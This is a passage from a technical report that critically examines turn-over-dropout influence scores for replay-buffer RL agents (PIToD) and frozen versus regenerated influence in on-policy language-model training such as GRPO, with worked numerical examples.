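Grouping makes the scores easier to detect but harder to interpret. A single score can cover both falls and good running within a group of 5,000 steps. Gottesman and colleagues could point a doctor to a single hour of a single patient's stay, but a PIToD score only identifies a stretch of training. The first group's score reflects random play as well as age, because the agent's first 5,000 actions are random.

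### How much two masks share

Hiraoka and colleagues chose to drop half the blocks in order to reduce the overlap between masks. If a mask drops each block with probability $p$, two masks agree on a given block with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

because the block must be off in both or on in both. This is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2, so two masks over 20 blocks agree on ten of them on average. At the 90% keep rate of the 2023 version, two masks would agree on 82% of the units.

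With $p = 1/2$, the formula from Hiraoka and colleagues gives a symmetric distribution, so overlaps above and below 50% are equally likely. This contradicts their statement that an overlap above 50% is very unlikely. With 20 blocks, two masks agree on more than ten blocks 41% of the time. Of the 44,850 pairs among 300 groups, about 58 should have masks that agree on at least 17 blocks. The groups in such a pair will tend to get similar scores even if their contents are very different.

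Overlap is a problem because flipping one group's mask also switches off some of the other groups' training. If the flipped mask leaves ten blocks on, another group trained none of them with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Complete deletion of a second group is therefore rare, but partial deletion is more common, and about 5% of the other groups, or 16 out of 299, are expected to have trained at most two of the ten blocks. Most of their training is also missing from the flipped-mask network, and the score includes the effect of its absence in the deleted group's influence.

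The number of active blocks also varies because each block is on or off with equal probability. Only 18% of masks keep exactly ten blocks, and about 4% keep fewer than six or more than 14. If the flipped mask leaves only six blocks on, the chance that another group trained none of them rises to 1 in 64, so the masked network loses about five of the other groups completely. Drawing masks with exactly ten active blocks would prevent this and make the two halves of a masked comparison the same size.

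To see whether overlap affects the scores, Hiraoka and colleagues measured the correlation between different groups' scores across ten training runs. The average correlation approached zero as training went on. On the Hopper task, they also tried dropping 25%, 10% and 5% of the blocks. The correlation between return scores rose as they dropped fewer blocks, while self-influence showed no clear change.

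More overlap could explain this, but so could the small size of the flipped sub-network. At a 5% dropout rate, the flipped mask keeps one of the twenty blocks on average. A policy with so little capacity probably performs badly whichever group it represents. Each score is then mostly the negative of the whole policy's return, which is the same for every group in a run. An average over all pairs would also hide the few pairs whose masks are nearly identical.

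### What the proof assumes

An appendix to the paper gives a proof that gradients from $e_i$ do not affect the flipped-mask networks. The proof assumes that an update with $e_i$ leaves the parameters that $\mathbf m_i$ switches off unchanged, which is true by construction. It also assumes that each masked network depends almost entirely on its own experience, with negligible effect from other experiences.

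Hiraoka and colleagues need the second assumption because $e_i$ can affect the targets for other experiences. When the agent trains on another experience $e_k$, the networks under $\mathbf m_k$ compute the target, and these networks usually include blocks that $e_i$ trained. If the networks under $\mathbf m_k$ depended only on $e_k$, $e_i$ could not affect the target.

This assumption doesn't hold for the agent they built. Each block trains on about half of all groups, which is 150 groups in the longer runs. If the agent replayed all groups equally often, a group would supply less than 1% of the training its own blocks received. Taken literally, the assumption also contradicts itself when networks share blocks. If groups 1 and 2 both use a block, applying the assumption to group 1 means that the block learns nothing from group 2, while applying it to group 2 means that the block learns nothing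 from group 1.

Masks that never overlap would satisfy the assumption, but 300 groups would then need at least 300 blocks. Each masked network would be trained on only its own group's 5,000 experiences, and the agent could not combine what it learned from different stretches of training. Sharing blocks between masks lets the agent learn from its whole history, but it violates the assumption, so the proof no longer holds. The scores may still be informative, but the evidence for this is experimental. When Hiraoka and colleagues tested self-influence, most scores had the expected sign.

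### How influence gets past the mask

An example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose a network has four blocks, A to D, and outputs the average of the active blocks' values, which all start at 0. Record 1 ends an episode with reward 1 and trains A and B, so both learn the value 1 for its state and action. Its flipped mask leaves C and D active.

Record 2 has the same state and action, ends the episode with reward 0, and trains B and C. The two blocks predict (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 and the target is 0, so training lowers each of them by 1/2, leaving C at −1/2. Without record 1, the prediction would have been correct from the start and C would have stayed at 0. Record 1 therefore affects C without training it, because training on record 2 corrects the joint error of B and C by adjusting both.

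If training stops there, the four blocks average 1/4 and the flipped half averages −1/4, so the estimated influence is −1/2. The true influence is −1/4, because the estimate without record 1 would be 0. Classifiers trained with turn-over dropout have the same leak. Kobayashi and colleagues write that an example does not affect the flipped-mask network at all, but this is true only of direct updates. The proof for PIToD doesn't account for the leak either, since it replaces the networks in the target but leaves the prediction unchanged.

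Q-learning adds a second leak through the targets. Suppose record 2 instead records a move from an earlier state to the state in record 1, with no reward and a discount factor of 0.9. Its target is 0.9 times the later state's value, as estimated by the blocks that record 2 trains. The table shows the estimated value of the earlier state and record 1's influence on that estimate under the full comparison.

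| Blocks that record 2 trains | Value from all four blocks | Value from C and D | Estimated influence | True influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| One of A and B, one of C and D | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 | −0.225 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six possible masks for record 2 fall in the middle row. In these cases, the block that record 1 trained contributes part of its value to the target, and a block from the flipped half is trained on that target. The flipped half then gives the earlier state the same value as the whole network does, so the score does not reflect the influence.

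In this example, the leak from the shared error exaggerates the influence and the leak from the shared target hides it. These distortions would be less extreme in a real buffer, where many records cover similar states, but they have no simple correction. Nearly all of the training contributes to them, because when a mask keeps ten of the 20 blocks, 99.8% of the other groups train at least one block from each half.

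Training each block as a separate small agent, with its own predictions, targets and policy, would close both leaks. A block that never trained on a group would then receive nothing from it through the updates. Kobayashi and colleagues mention a similar approach that takes more compute, in which researchers trained thousands of models on different subsets of a dataset to measure memorization. However, each block would have to learn the task alone, which could lower the agent's performance.

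Even with separate blocks, an experience could still affect the flipped-mask network indirectly. The whole policy chooses the actions, so an experience also shapes later rollouts, as Hu and colleagues point out, and the flipped-mask network trains on those rollouts. In the earlier example with two buttons, the flipped mask for the lucky first press would remove that press but keep the eight presses that followed from it.

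A PIToD score is therefore closer to a frozen-future influence than to a regenerated-future one. For estimating frozen-future influence, it has an advantage over retraining on a finished buffer. The flipped-mask network learned while the buffer was growing, as the original agent did, and its blocks helped choose the actions, so it should be less affected by the problem that Ostrovski and colleagues found in passive agents. However, an engineer can't use the method on an agent that has already been trained without masks. Hiraoka and colleagues also warn that masking may change what the agent learns, so the scores may not describe an ordinary SAC agent.

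## How accurate and how useful the turn-over dropout estimates are

Hiraoka and colleagues tested policy iteration with turn-over dropout (PIToD) on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. Nobody knows the true influence of a group of experiences on an agent, so they began with a measure whose sign they could predict.

### The sign of self-influence

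Training on an experience should improve a network's results on that experience. For the Q-function, Hiraoka and colleagues measure the TD error. The half of the network under the flipped mask never trained on the experience, so its error should be larger and the self-influence positive. For the policy, they measure the Q-value of the policy's action in the stored state. The flipped half should pick an action with a lower value, so the self-influence should be negative.

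The sign was right for over 90% of experiences in the Q-function test, and for between just over 70% and over 90% in the policy test, depending on the robot. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the masks keep part of an experience's effect out of the flipped half. The weaker result for the policy isn't surprising, because a walking robot passes through similar states thousands of times, and half a network that learned from other stretches of walking will often choose much the same action. The true difference is then small, and noise can reverse its sign.

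However, the expected sign is the same for every experience, so a program that always answered "positive" for the Q-function, without looking at the agent, would score 100%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the scores have the right size or rank the experiences correctly, and an engineer looking for the most harmful experiences needs a correct ranking.

The first four-block example from the previous section shows how a score can pass the test and still be wrong. Record 1, with reward 1, was used to train blocks A and B. Record 2, with the same state and action but reward 0, was used to train blocks B and C. After training, the four blocks have the values 1, 1/2, −1/2 and 0.

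| Network | Estimate for record 1 | Squared error on record 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks A and B (record 1's mask) | 3/4 | 1/16 |
| Blocks C and D (flipped mask) | −1/4 | 25/16 |
| All four blocks | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| All four blocks, trained without record 1 | 0 | 1 |

The masked comparison gives a self-influence of 25/16 − 1/16 = 1.5. The true value is 1 − 9/16, or about 0.44. The estimate has the right sign but is more than three times the true value.

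### Retraining as a check, and the time it takes

A direct test would retrain the agent without one group of experiences and compare the change in its return with that group's PIToD score. The 2024 version of the work, which preceded its 2025 publication in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, reports no such test. Its conclusion that PIToD estimates influence accurately is based on the sign of self-influence. Hiraoka and colleagues estimated how long leave-one-out (LOO) would take but did not run it.

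On Humanoid, PIToD took about 140,000 seconds, or a little over a day and a half, while LOO would take an estimated 40 million seconds, or about 15 months. The LOO estimate is about 290 times as long, close to the number of groups in a Humanoid run (300), because LOO needs a full training run for each group and PIToD needs only one run in total.

The saving therefore grows with the number of groups the engineer wants to score, from about tenfold for ten groups to roughly 300-fold for 300. The retrainings are also independent, so an engineer with many machines could run them in parallel and wait only a few days. The times come from a machine with Tesla K80 graphics cards, which were already old. Newer hardware would shorten both times and should leave their ratio about the same.

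These figures also suggest that a small direct test was feasible. Retraining without each of ten groups, plus once on the full data as a baseline, would take eleven runs, or about 17 days on one such machine. The retrained agents would need the same masks as the original, since otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of deleting experiences with the effect of removing the masks. The program could also add the stored experiences to the buffer in their original order, so that the retrained agent doesn't see all the data from the start. Differences between random seeds would require several repeats, but the total time would still be far below 15 months.

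### Repairing agents that performed badly

Besides scoring a group, PIToD can delete its influence, because the agent only has to run with that group's flipped mask. Hiraoka and colleagues used this to repair agents. Every 50,000 steps, their program does the following for the policy:

1. Run the policy under the flipped mask of each group in the buffer, and record the return.
2. Choose the mask with the highest return.
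3. If that return is higher than the whole policy's, measure the return of the policy under the chosen mask and report it as the repaired policy's result.

The program repairs the Q-function in the same way, but picks the mask with the lowest Q-bias. This is the relative gap between the Q-function's estimates and the returns that the policy actually earns:

$$L_{\text{bias}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{|Q(s_t,a_t) - G_t|}{|G_t|}\right],$$

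where $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards. (The printed formula discounts each reward from the start of the episode instead, which is probably a misprint. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a perfect Q-function would then look about 150 times too high after 500 steps.)

The repairs do not feed back into training. After each round of scoring, the agent continues to learn with the whole network.

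Hiraoka and colleagues trained ten agents on each robot. They assessed the policy repair on the two agents with the lowest returns and the Q-function repair on the two with the highest Q-bias. On Hopper, the average return of the two lowest-return agents rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000, and returns also improved on Walker2d. On Humanoid, the Q-bias fell from about 30 to about 20 late in training, and it also fell on Ant.

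A threefold gain in return is large, but several features of the procedure would produce some gain even if the scores contained no information about the experiences.

The program picks the best of many noisy results. Suppose all 125 flipped-mask policies on Hopper have a true return of 1,000, and the measured returns vary around it with a standard deviation of 500. The highest measured return will be about 2,300 on average, even though no policy is better than the others. With a standard deviation of nearly 800, it would average 3,000. Testing the chosen policy again would reveal the error, because its return would average 1,000. Step 3 may be such a test, but it is unclear from the printed algorithm whether the program runs the policy again or reuses the return from step 1.

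The measurements are probably quite noisy. Hiraoka and colleagues report that evaluating the returns took up to 3 million extra interactions with the environment. A run of 1.5 million steps has 30 rounds of scoring, with ten groups in the first round and 300 in the last, for a total of 4,650 scores. If the 3 million interactions are for one run, each score uses about 650 of them on average. An episode in these simulators normally lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a typical score may come from a single episode.

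Choosing the worst agents also makes a gain more likely, because an agent can be among the worst two of ten partly due to an unlucky test, and its next test will then tend to be better. In addition, step 3 accepts a repair only if the measured return went up, so the method never reports a repair that looked harmful when the program chose it.

The gain on Hopper may still be real, but that wouldn't prove that the deleted experiences caused the problem. Each repaired policy is a different half of the network, and one half may work better than the whole. For example, if one of the 20 blocks produces bad actions, about half of all flipped masks will leave that block out. Roughly 60 of the 125 groups would then seem harmful, whatever their experiences contained. Counting the masks that improve the return would help distinguish this case from one in which a single group did the damage. The random-mask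 control from the previous section would also help. If the best of 125 random masks repairs the agent equally well, the repair tells the engineer nothing about the data.

Hiraoka and colleagues examined the experiences themselves and found that some of those that lowered returns on Hopper showed the robot stumbling or falling, which is plausible. But a hopping robot falls often while it learns, so many groups that the method did not select probably contain falls too. The finding would be stronger if they had compared how often the robot fell in the selected groups and in the others.

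The extra interactions also limit where the method is useful. The three million steps are twice as many as the agent used for training. This may be acceptable in a fast simulator, but a real robot would have to run hundreds of altered policies and would fall with some of them. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest looking for substitute measures that need no new interactions. The self-influence test already uses only stored experiences, as does any measure based on the TD error. A good substitute would also have to predict the return, and they haven't tested one.

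### Experiences with false rewards

In another experiment, Hiraoka and colleagues deliberately added harmful experiences to see whether the method could find them. They used eight tasks from DM Control, a set of simulated control problems that includes a swimming fish and a running cheetah. Halfway through training, they added 5,000 experiences to the agent's buffer with each reward multiplied by −100, so the best behaviour looked like the worst. A good method should identify this group as harmful.

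The planted group of experiences with false rewards strongly influenced the TD error in Q-function updates in seven of the eight tasks, all except the running humanoid. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy, because rewards a hundred times larger than normal produce huge errors in any network that hasn't learned them.

The Q-bias scores were more surprising, because the planted group appeared to reduce the bias and so ranked among the most helpful experiences in the buffer. After this group entered the buffer, some other experiences began to look harmful. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the false rewards hinder learning from the other experiences.

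The leak through blocks' shared error could also explain the result. For example, the four-block Q-function could train on five records that have the same state and action and all end the episode. One is planted, with reward −100, and trains A and B. The other four have the correct reward of 1 and train the pairs A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. Training can fit all five records exactly, with A and B at −100 and C and D at 102.

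| Active blocks | Estimate | Error against the true value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (planted record's mask) | −100 | 101 |
| A and C (mask of a correct record) | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 1 | 0 |
| C and D (planted record's flipped mask) | 102 | 101 |

The blocks that never trained on the planted record have learned to compensate for those that did. Once the flipped mask switches off A and B, nothing balances C and D, and the estimate jumps to 102. The score implies that removing the planted record would add an error of 101. But if the agent had trained without the record, all four blocks would have settled at 1 and the estimate would still be right, so the true influence is zero. Real blocks are neural networks and real experiences cover many states, so this may not have happened in the experiment, but the example shows that PIToD can give a large positive score to a false record.

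The repairs in these tasks are hard to interpret for the same reason. Q-bias fell in six of the eight tasks, but deleting the planted group seemed to raise it. The program chooses the mask that lowers the bias most, so it must have removed a different group in any task where the planted group had this positive score. Returns also improved, most for the swimming fish. Hiraoka and colleagues say that PIToD identified the planted data through the TD-error and Q-bias scores, and they don't claim that the return scores did so. An engineer who didn't know about the false rewards could therefore have improved the agent without finding them.

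### Older experiences

Older experiences tended to have more influence than newer ones, which fits the primacy bias that Nikishin and colleagues described. Older experiences also often made the Q-bias worse, particularly on Humanoid.

Part of this pattern may arise because early experiences are replayed more often. The agent draws four batches of 256, or 1,024 experiences, at every step. It never discards any, because the buffer holds 2 million experiences and the longest runs last 1.5 million steps. In those runs, an experience stored at step $t$ is replayed about $1024 \ln(1{,}500{,}000/t)$ times by the end of training.

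| Step at which the agent stored it | Expected number of draws |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | 4,700 |
| 150,000 | 2,400 |
| 750,000 | 710 |
| 1,485,000 | 10 |

An experience from the first 1% of training has therefore been drawn to update its blocks several hundred times as often as one from the last 1%. Old experiences could score higher just because they were drawn more often, even if they weren't more instructive and networks aren't especially sensitive to what they learn first. An analyst could separate these explanations by comparing groups with equal numbers of draws, for example by sampling new experiences more often until they catch up.

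Old experiences also come from weaker policies. An early Humanoid policy falls within a few steps, and its experiences cover states that a policy that walks well rarely visits. These experiences could raise the Q-bias by using up the network's capacity on those states, regardless of how often the agent replays them.

### Two other agents

Hiraoka and colleagues repeated the repairs with two variants of the Soft Actor-Critic agent. DroQToD is based on DroQ, which uses ordinary dropout at a 1% rate and layer normalization in its Q-function. ResetToD gives the policy and the Q-function new random parameters every 100,000 steps and keeps the buffer, much as Nikishin and colleagues did.

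| Agent | Return after repair | Q-bias after repair |
|---|---|---|
| DroQToD | improved, especially on Hopper | reduced, especially on Humanoid |
| ResetToD | improved on all four robots | reduced early in training on Ant and Walker2d |

With DroQToD, the older experiences again worsened the Q-bias, but only early in training. Some of the experiences that lowered its returns on Humanoid showed wobbly movement. These results make it less likely that the repairs depend on one particular agent. The selection problem remains, because the procedure for choosing the best mask is the same.

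The result for ResetToD needs extra caution. The program scores the groups every 50,000 steps and resets the networks every 100,000, so every second round of scoring coincides with a reset. The description of the agent doesn't give the order of the two. This is a problem only if the reset comes first, because the program then compares networks that have learned nothing, and the best of several hundred random half-networks will usually beat the whole network.

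ResetToD could help explain the influence of old experiences. After a reset, the replay count of every experience already in the buffer restarts at zero, and the agent replays these experiences equally often from then on. If the oldest of them still had the highest influence just before the next reset, the number of replays could not be the reason.

### How masking changes the agent

Hiraoka and colleagues write that the masks may need further work before the method is practical, even with the 20-block design. Their comparison of designs includes four masked agents but no unmasked one, so it doesn't show how much performance is still lost to masking.

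They also identify the overlap between masks as a problem, and would like a way to store experiences in a network so that switching off one leaves the others intact.

The limitation called invasiveness, that masks may change what the agent learns, is harder to remove. The five records with the planted reward illustrate it. An ordinary Q-function with a single value for that state and action would converge to the average of the rewards, −19.2, so the planted record would do serious damage. The masked network learns the correct value of 1 because it can confine the false reward to the combination of A and B. Even a perfect influence score for the masked network would therefore show no harm from the planted record, and an engineer who applied that result to the ordinary agent would keep the record that distorted its estimate.

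## Why training without a replay buffer changes the question

The methods so far score experiences kept in a replay buffer or in a fixed dataset such as the hospital records. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses neither. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that this training is almost entirely on-policy.

### One round of training

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually arrives only at the end, for instance when a checking program compares the answer with the correct one. One round of training goes as follows:

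1. Draw a set of prompts, and let the current model write several responses to each.
2. Score every response.
3. Turn the scores into advantages.
4. Adjust the model for one or a few gradient steps, so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely.
5. Discard the responses and start again with the adjusted model.

PPO trains a critic to help estimate an advantage for every token. The critic is typically as large as the language model itself, so it doubles the memory needed. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the more common choice, has no critic. It compares the responses to one prompt with each other. If $G$ responses have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, every token in response $i$ gets the advantage

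$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

For each token, training then tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps $\rho$ within the given range. The ratio starts at 1 in each round, and with $\epsilon = 0.2$ a token from a good response gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%.

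Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a prompt, and each earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of about 3.9, and each wrong one has about −0.26. Later in training, when 15 of the 16 are correct, each correct response has an advantage of only 0.26. When all 16 are correct, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the group.

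### What disappears with the buffer

An experience in a replay buffer can be tracked throughout training, and policy iteration with turn-over dropout (PIToD) relies on this by giving each experience a fixed identifier and mask. In GRPO, a prompt may come back, but the model writes new responses to it. Even if it wrote the same correct response in both of the situations above, the copy from the first would have fifteen times the advantage of the copy from the second. Scoring the response without specifying the round would therefore mix two very different events.

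A stored experience also builds up influence through repeated use. Hiraoka and colleagues drew the average experience about 1,000 times. Standard GRPO, by contrast, uses each response for a single update, according to *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026).

There is also no finished dataset to delete from. An engineer could log every response and rerun training on the log with one response removed, but the changed model would then train on text that a slightly different model wrote. Its ratios $\rho$ would no longer start at 1, and some tokens could start outside the clipping range and get no gradient. GRPO assumes fresh data, whereas Soft Actor-Critic is designed to be able to learn from other policies' data, although the passive agents of Ostrovski and colleagues show that this can go badly.

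Even within one group, deleting a response can mean two things, and the response's influence depends on which is meant. If an engineer removes the only correct response of 16 and recomputes the advantages, the other 15 have equal rewards and contribute nothing to the update. If the engineer keeps the old advantages, those 15 still push the model away from their wrong answers.

The natural unit is therefore one use of a response, or part of one, in a particular update to a particular version of the model.

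### Rege's classification and definitions

Rege builds a theory around occurrences. The starting point is the classification from the beginning of the report, by unit, later data and measure. It places some of the methods as follows:

| Method | Unit | Later data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | transition in a fixed dataset | fixed | estimated value of a policy |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | experience in a replay buffer | fixed buffer | final agent's performance |
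| Hu and colleagues | record from a recent rollout buffer | short window | action or return at a nearby checkpoint |
| Rege | one occurrence | new data from the changed learner | final learned system |

In the formal model, a learner collects a record in each of $T$ rounds, which depends on its current state, and then updates that state. Each update has a weight, normally 1. Setting the weight of round $t$ to 0 means the learner collected the record but learned nothing from it.

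Let $h$ be the history up to and including round $t$, and let $c$ be a continuation, meaning one possible sequence of later records. Write $F(h,c)$ for the final measure after ordinary training on $h$ and $c$, and $F_{-t}(h,c)$ for the same measure when the update in round $t$ has weight 0. For one continuation, the frozen-future influence is

$$F_{-t}(h,c) - F(h,c).$$

Rege calls this kind of comparison "replay", which here means running the learner through a fixed log and has nothing to do with a replay buffer. The regenerated-future influence, Rege's "interventional" effect, also lets the probabilities of the continuations change:

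$$\sum_c P_{-t}(c \mid h)\, F_{-t}(h,c) \;-\; \sum_c P(c \mid h)\, F(h,c).$$

$P(c \mid h)$ is the probability that the original learner goes on to collect $c$, and $P_{-t}(c \mid h)$ is the same probability for the learner that skipped the update. If a researcher fixed the whole log instead of $h$, nothing could change and only the frozen version would remain. Fixing less than $h$ would average the comparison over many possible records in round $t$, so it would no longer be specific to the record in question.

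Adding and subtracting one term splits the regenerated version into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_c P(c \mid h)\big[F_{-t}(h,c) - F(h,c)\big]}_{\text{average frozen-future influence}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \big[P_{-t}(c \mid h) - P(c \mid h)\big]F_{-t}(h,c)}_{\text{shift in later data}}.$$

Rege proves the corresponding result for very small changes in weight. The shift is zero when the learner has no effect on later data.

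### An example with opposite signs

Rege's example has two buttons and two rounds. The learner presses button A with probability $p$ and otherwise presses B. If A gives a reward of 1, the log-odds of A, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, rise by $\eta/p$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If B gives a reward of 1, they fall by $\eta/(1-p)$. A reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. Dividing by the probability makes the update larger when a rarely pressed button gives a reward.

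The learner starts with $p = 1/4$ and a step size of (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27. It presses A and receives 1, which raises $p$ to exactly 1/2. The proof holds for any second-round step size above 1, provided that A always gives a reward and B does so almost as often. In this example, the second-round step size is 2 and B gives a reward 99% of the time. The measure is the final probability of pressing A, the better button.

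| Second press | Final $p$ with the first update | Final $p$ without it | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 50% | 25% |
| B pays 1 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 49.5% | 74.25% |
| B pays 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.75% |

Skipping the first update lowers the average final $p$ from 0.502 to 0.268, because the learner would then press A only a quarter of the time. The regenerated-future influence is therefore −0.234, which means that the first press helped a great deal. If the update is skipped but the chances are kept at their original values, the average final $p$ rises to 0.512. The average frozen-future influence is therefore +0.010, which makes the press appear to have hurt. The difference between the two influences, −0.244, comes from the shift in later data.

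The frozen version goes wrong because it divides by $p$. A learner that skipped the first update still has $p = 1/4$, so a recorded press of A moves its log-odds by 8 instead of 4, and they end up higher than the original's. The learner presses A as often on the frozen log as the original did, although it would rarely have done so on its own.

With the same numbers, Rege's rates of change, which have the opposite sign, are −0.018 for the frozen version and +0.246 for the regenerated one. The paper's main text explains the disagreement with an example in which a learner presses the worse button, receives 0 and therefore moves to the better one. This doesn't match the update rule, in which a reward of 0 has no effect, and the proof uses a press of the better button that is rewarded.

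With these step sizes, the two influences of a full deletion have opposite signs only if B gives a reward more than about 92% of the time. The buttons are then so similar that the choice between them hardly matters. In the case above, the regenerated influence on expected reward is only about −0.002. The example proves that the sign can be wrong, but it is not evidence that this happens often in real training.

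### When logs are not enough

Rege proves that, in general, a researcher cannot recover the regenerated influence from frozen data, however good the data are. This holds even if the researcher knows the probability of every continuation under the original learner and the frozen response to any change of weight in each one.

The proof uses a family of simple environments. After the first round, the learner's state $\theta$ is 0 if it updated normally and −1 if it skipped the update. In the second round, the environment returns 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\gamma$ is a fixed property of the environment. This returned value is the final measure.

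| $\gamma$ | Chance of a 1 for the original learner | Frozen-future influence | Regenerated-future influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 1/2 | 0 | +0.38 |

The original learner is always in state 0 when the second round begins, so its logs look the same for every $\gamma$. They don't show how the environment would respond to a learner in state −1, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

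Logs can be enough if the learner affects later data only through its actions. The situations it meets and the rewards it receives may depend on earlier records, but not directly on its internal state. The probabilities of everything except the actions then cancel, and each continuation needs only a weight:

$$P_{-t}(c \mid h) = P(c \mid h) \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{-t}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi(a_s \mid x_s)}.$$

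In round $s$, $x_s$ is the situation, $a_s$ is the action, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{-t}$ are the policies of the original and changed learners. This is importance sampling, as in off-policy evaluation. The researcher must know the action probabilities and the update rule, and be able to compute the final measure from the logged data. Any continuation possible for the changed learner must also have been possible for the original one, a condition called overlap.

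The two-button example meets these conditions. The changed learner presses A with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, so continuations with A get a weight of 1/2 and those with B get 3/2. Applying these weights to the original learner's data, without any new presses, gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.495 × 1.5 × 0.023 + 0.005 × 1.5 × 0.25, or about 0.268, the same as before.

Language-model training comes close to meeting the conditions in principle. The model's token probabilities are available, and a fixed checking program gives rewards that depend only on the text. If the model samples from its full distribution, every token has a nonzero probability, so the overlap condition holds. A reward model that trains alongside the language model could violate the condition on rewards, and a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens could violate overlap.

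In practice, the weights would be unusable over a long run. Suppose that skipping one update changes the log-probability of each later token by about 0.001, up or down at random, and that each round contains a million tokens. The logarithm of the weight then varies by about 1 after one round and by about 10 after a hundred. A difference of 10 changes the weight by a factor of more than 20,000, so a few continuations would dominate the average. The formula also averages over many continuations from the same history, but one training run provides only one.

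Researchers can instead let only part of the future change. Rege defines a family of measures in which the changed learner affects the data for the next $L$ rounds, after which the original learner's probabilities apply again. Setting $L = 0$ gives the average frozen-future influence, and letting $L$ cover all remaining rounds gives the regenerated influence. The method of Hu and colleagues, which scores records within a single round, can be read as a proxy for a measure with a small $L$.

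Rege also proves that, in the two-button problem, the gap between the frozen and regenerated versions shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that $p$ stays away from 0 and 1. But when the learning rate is constant, the bound on the gap also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $p$ between 1/4 and 3/4, this bound is as large as the bound on the frozen influence after five rounds. The true gap may be much smaller, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the problem in long training runs.

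### Replay agents have the same problem

A replay agent also collects its own data, and both leave-one-out and PIToD hold that data fixed. In the longer runs of Hiraoka and colleagues, the score for the first group of 5,000 experiences therefore excludes that group's effect on what the agent collected in the other 299 groups.

Rege's formal model doesn't cover replay agents directly. To cover them, it would need a learner state that includes both the parameters and the buffer, and separate events for collecting an experience and drawing one from the buffer.

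Without a replay buffer, a researcher has to decide whether removing an experience also changes the data collected after it before defining that experience's influence. The same choice exists with a replay buffer, but it is easy to miss because a finished buffer looks like an ordinary dataset, where one item can be deleted and the rest left alone.

### Language-model trainers that keep their responses

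Some language-model trainers do store responses, mainly to save computation. Yoo and colleagues write that producing responses accounts for most of the cost of GRPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes several approaches:

| Trainer | Responses it reuses | When it reuses them |
|---|---|---|
| RLEP | verified correct ones from earlier runs | at every update |
| RePO | older ones, chosen for example by recency or reward | after a set point in training |
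| EFRame | ones with high advantages on difficult prompts | every few steps |
| ARPO | a past success on the same task | when all new attempts fail |

The idea has also spread to agents that act over many steps. *TrajEvolve* (2026) reports that buffers of past trajectories have made learning more stable in ALFWorld and WebShop, which simulate household tasks and online shopping.

Stored responses go out of date quickly because a language model's policy changes a lot with each update. Yoo and colleagues remove any response older than ten training steps, the best of the limits they tried. They keep every fresh response in the batch and add half as many old ones, favouring those with large positive or negative advantages. They can't recompute an old advantage without regenerating the whole group of responses, so they use the stored one.

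This method's average score across five mathematics benchmarks was higher than ordinary GRPO's by 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 percentage points for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. The largest gain is the least certain, since results for the 4-billion-parameter model varied by more than two points between runs. For that model, two simpler designs that drew the batch from a single pool of old and new responses did worse than training without a buffer.

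*Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) stores up to 512 groups of 16 responses and combines 128 old groups with 256 new ones in each batch. It keeps each group's original probabilities and advantages, and checks how far the policy has drifted before reusing the group. If every new group entered the buffer, it would hold only the last two batches. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) also fills part of each batch from a buffer of recent responses, using importance ratios against the policies that generated them. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* lowers a response's priority as its age in gradient steps increases.

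These trainers are closer to the replay case, but mostly not by much. Yoo and colleagues add half as many old responses as new ones at each step, so the average response is used about 1.5 times, compared with about 1,000 times for an experience in Hiraoka and colleagues' agent. *Headroom-Drift Replay* uses the same ratio of old to new. RLEP is a better match, because its responses from earlier runs exist before training starts and can be reused at any update. One of them could be deleted and the model retrained, but the deletion would also change the fresh responses the model writes during training, so the frozen and regenerated versions would still differ.

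Earlier methods relied on scoring TD errors or masking a Q-function, and language-model trainers also lack both of these. Replay agents such as Soft Actor-Critic learn from old data through a Q-function, while language-model trainers mostly reuse old responses through probability ratios. The survey found no language-model trainer in the style of Soft Actor-Critic. It attributes this to the computation needed to pass gradients through a large critic and to the size of the vocabulary, which gives 32,000 to 150,000 possible actions at each step.

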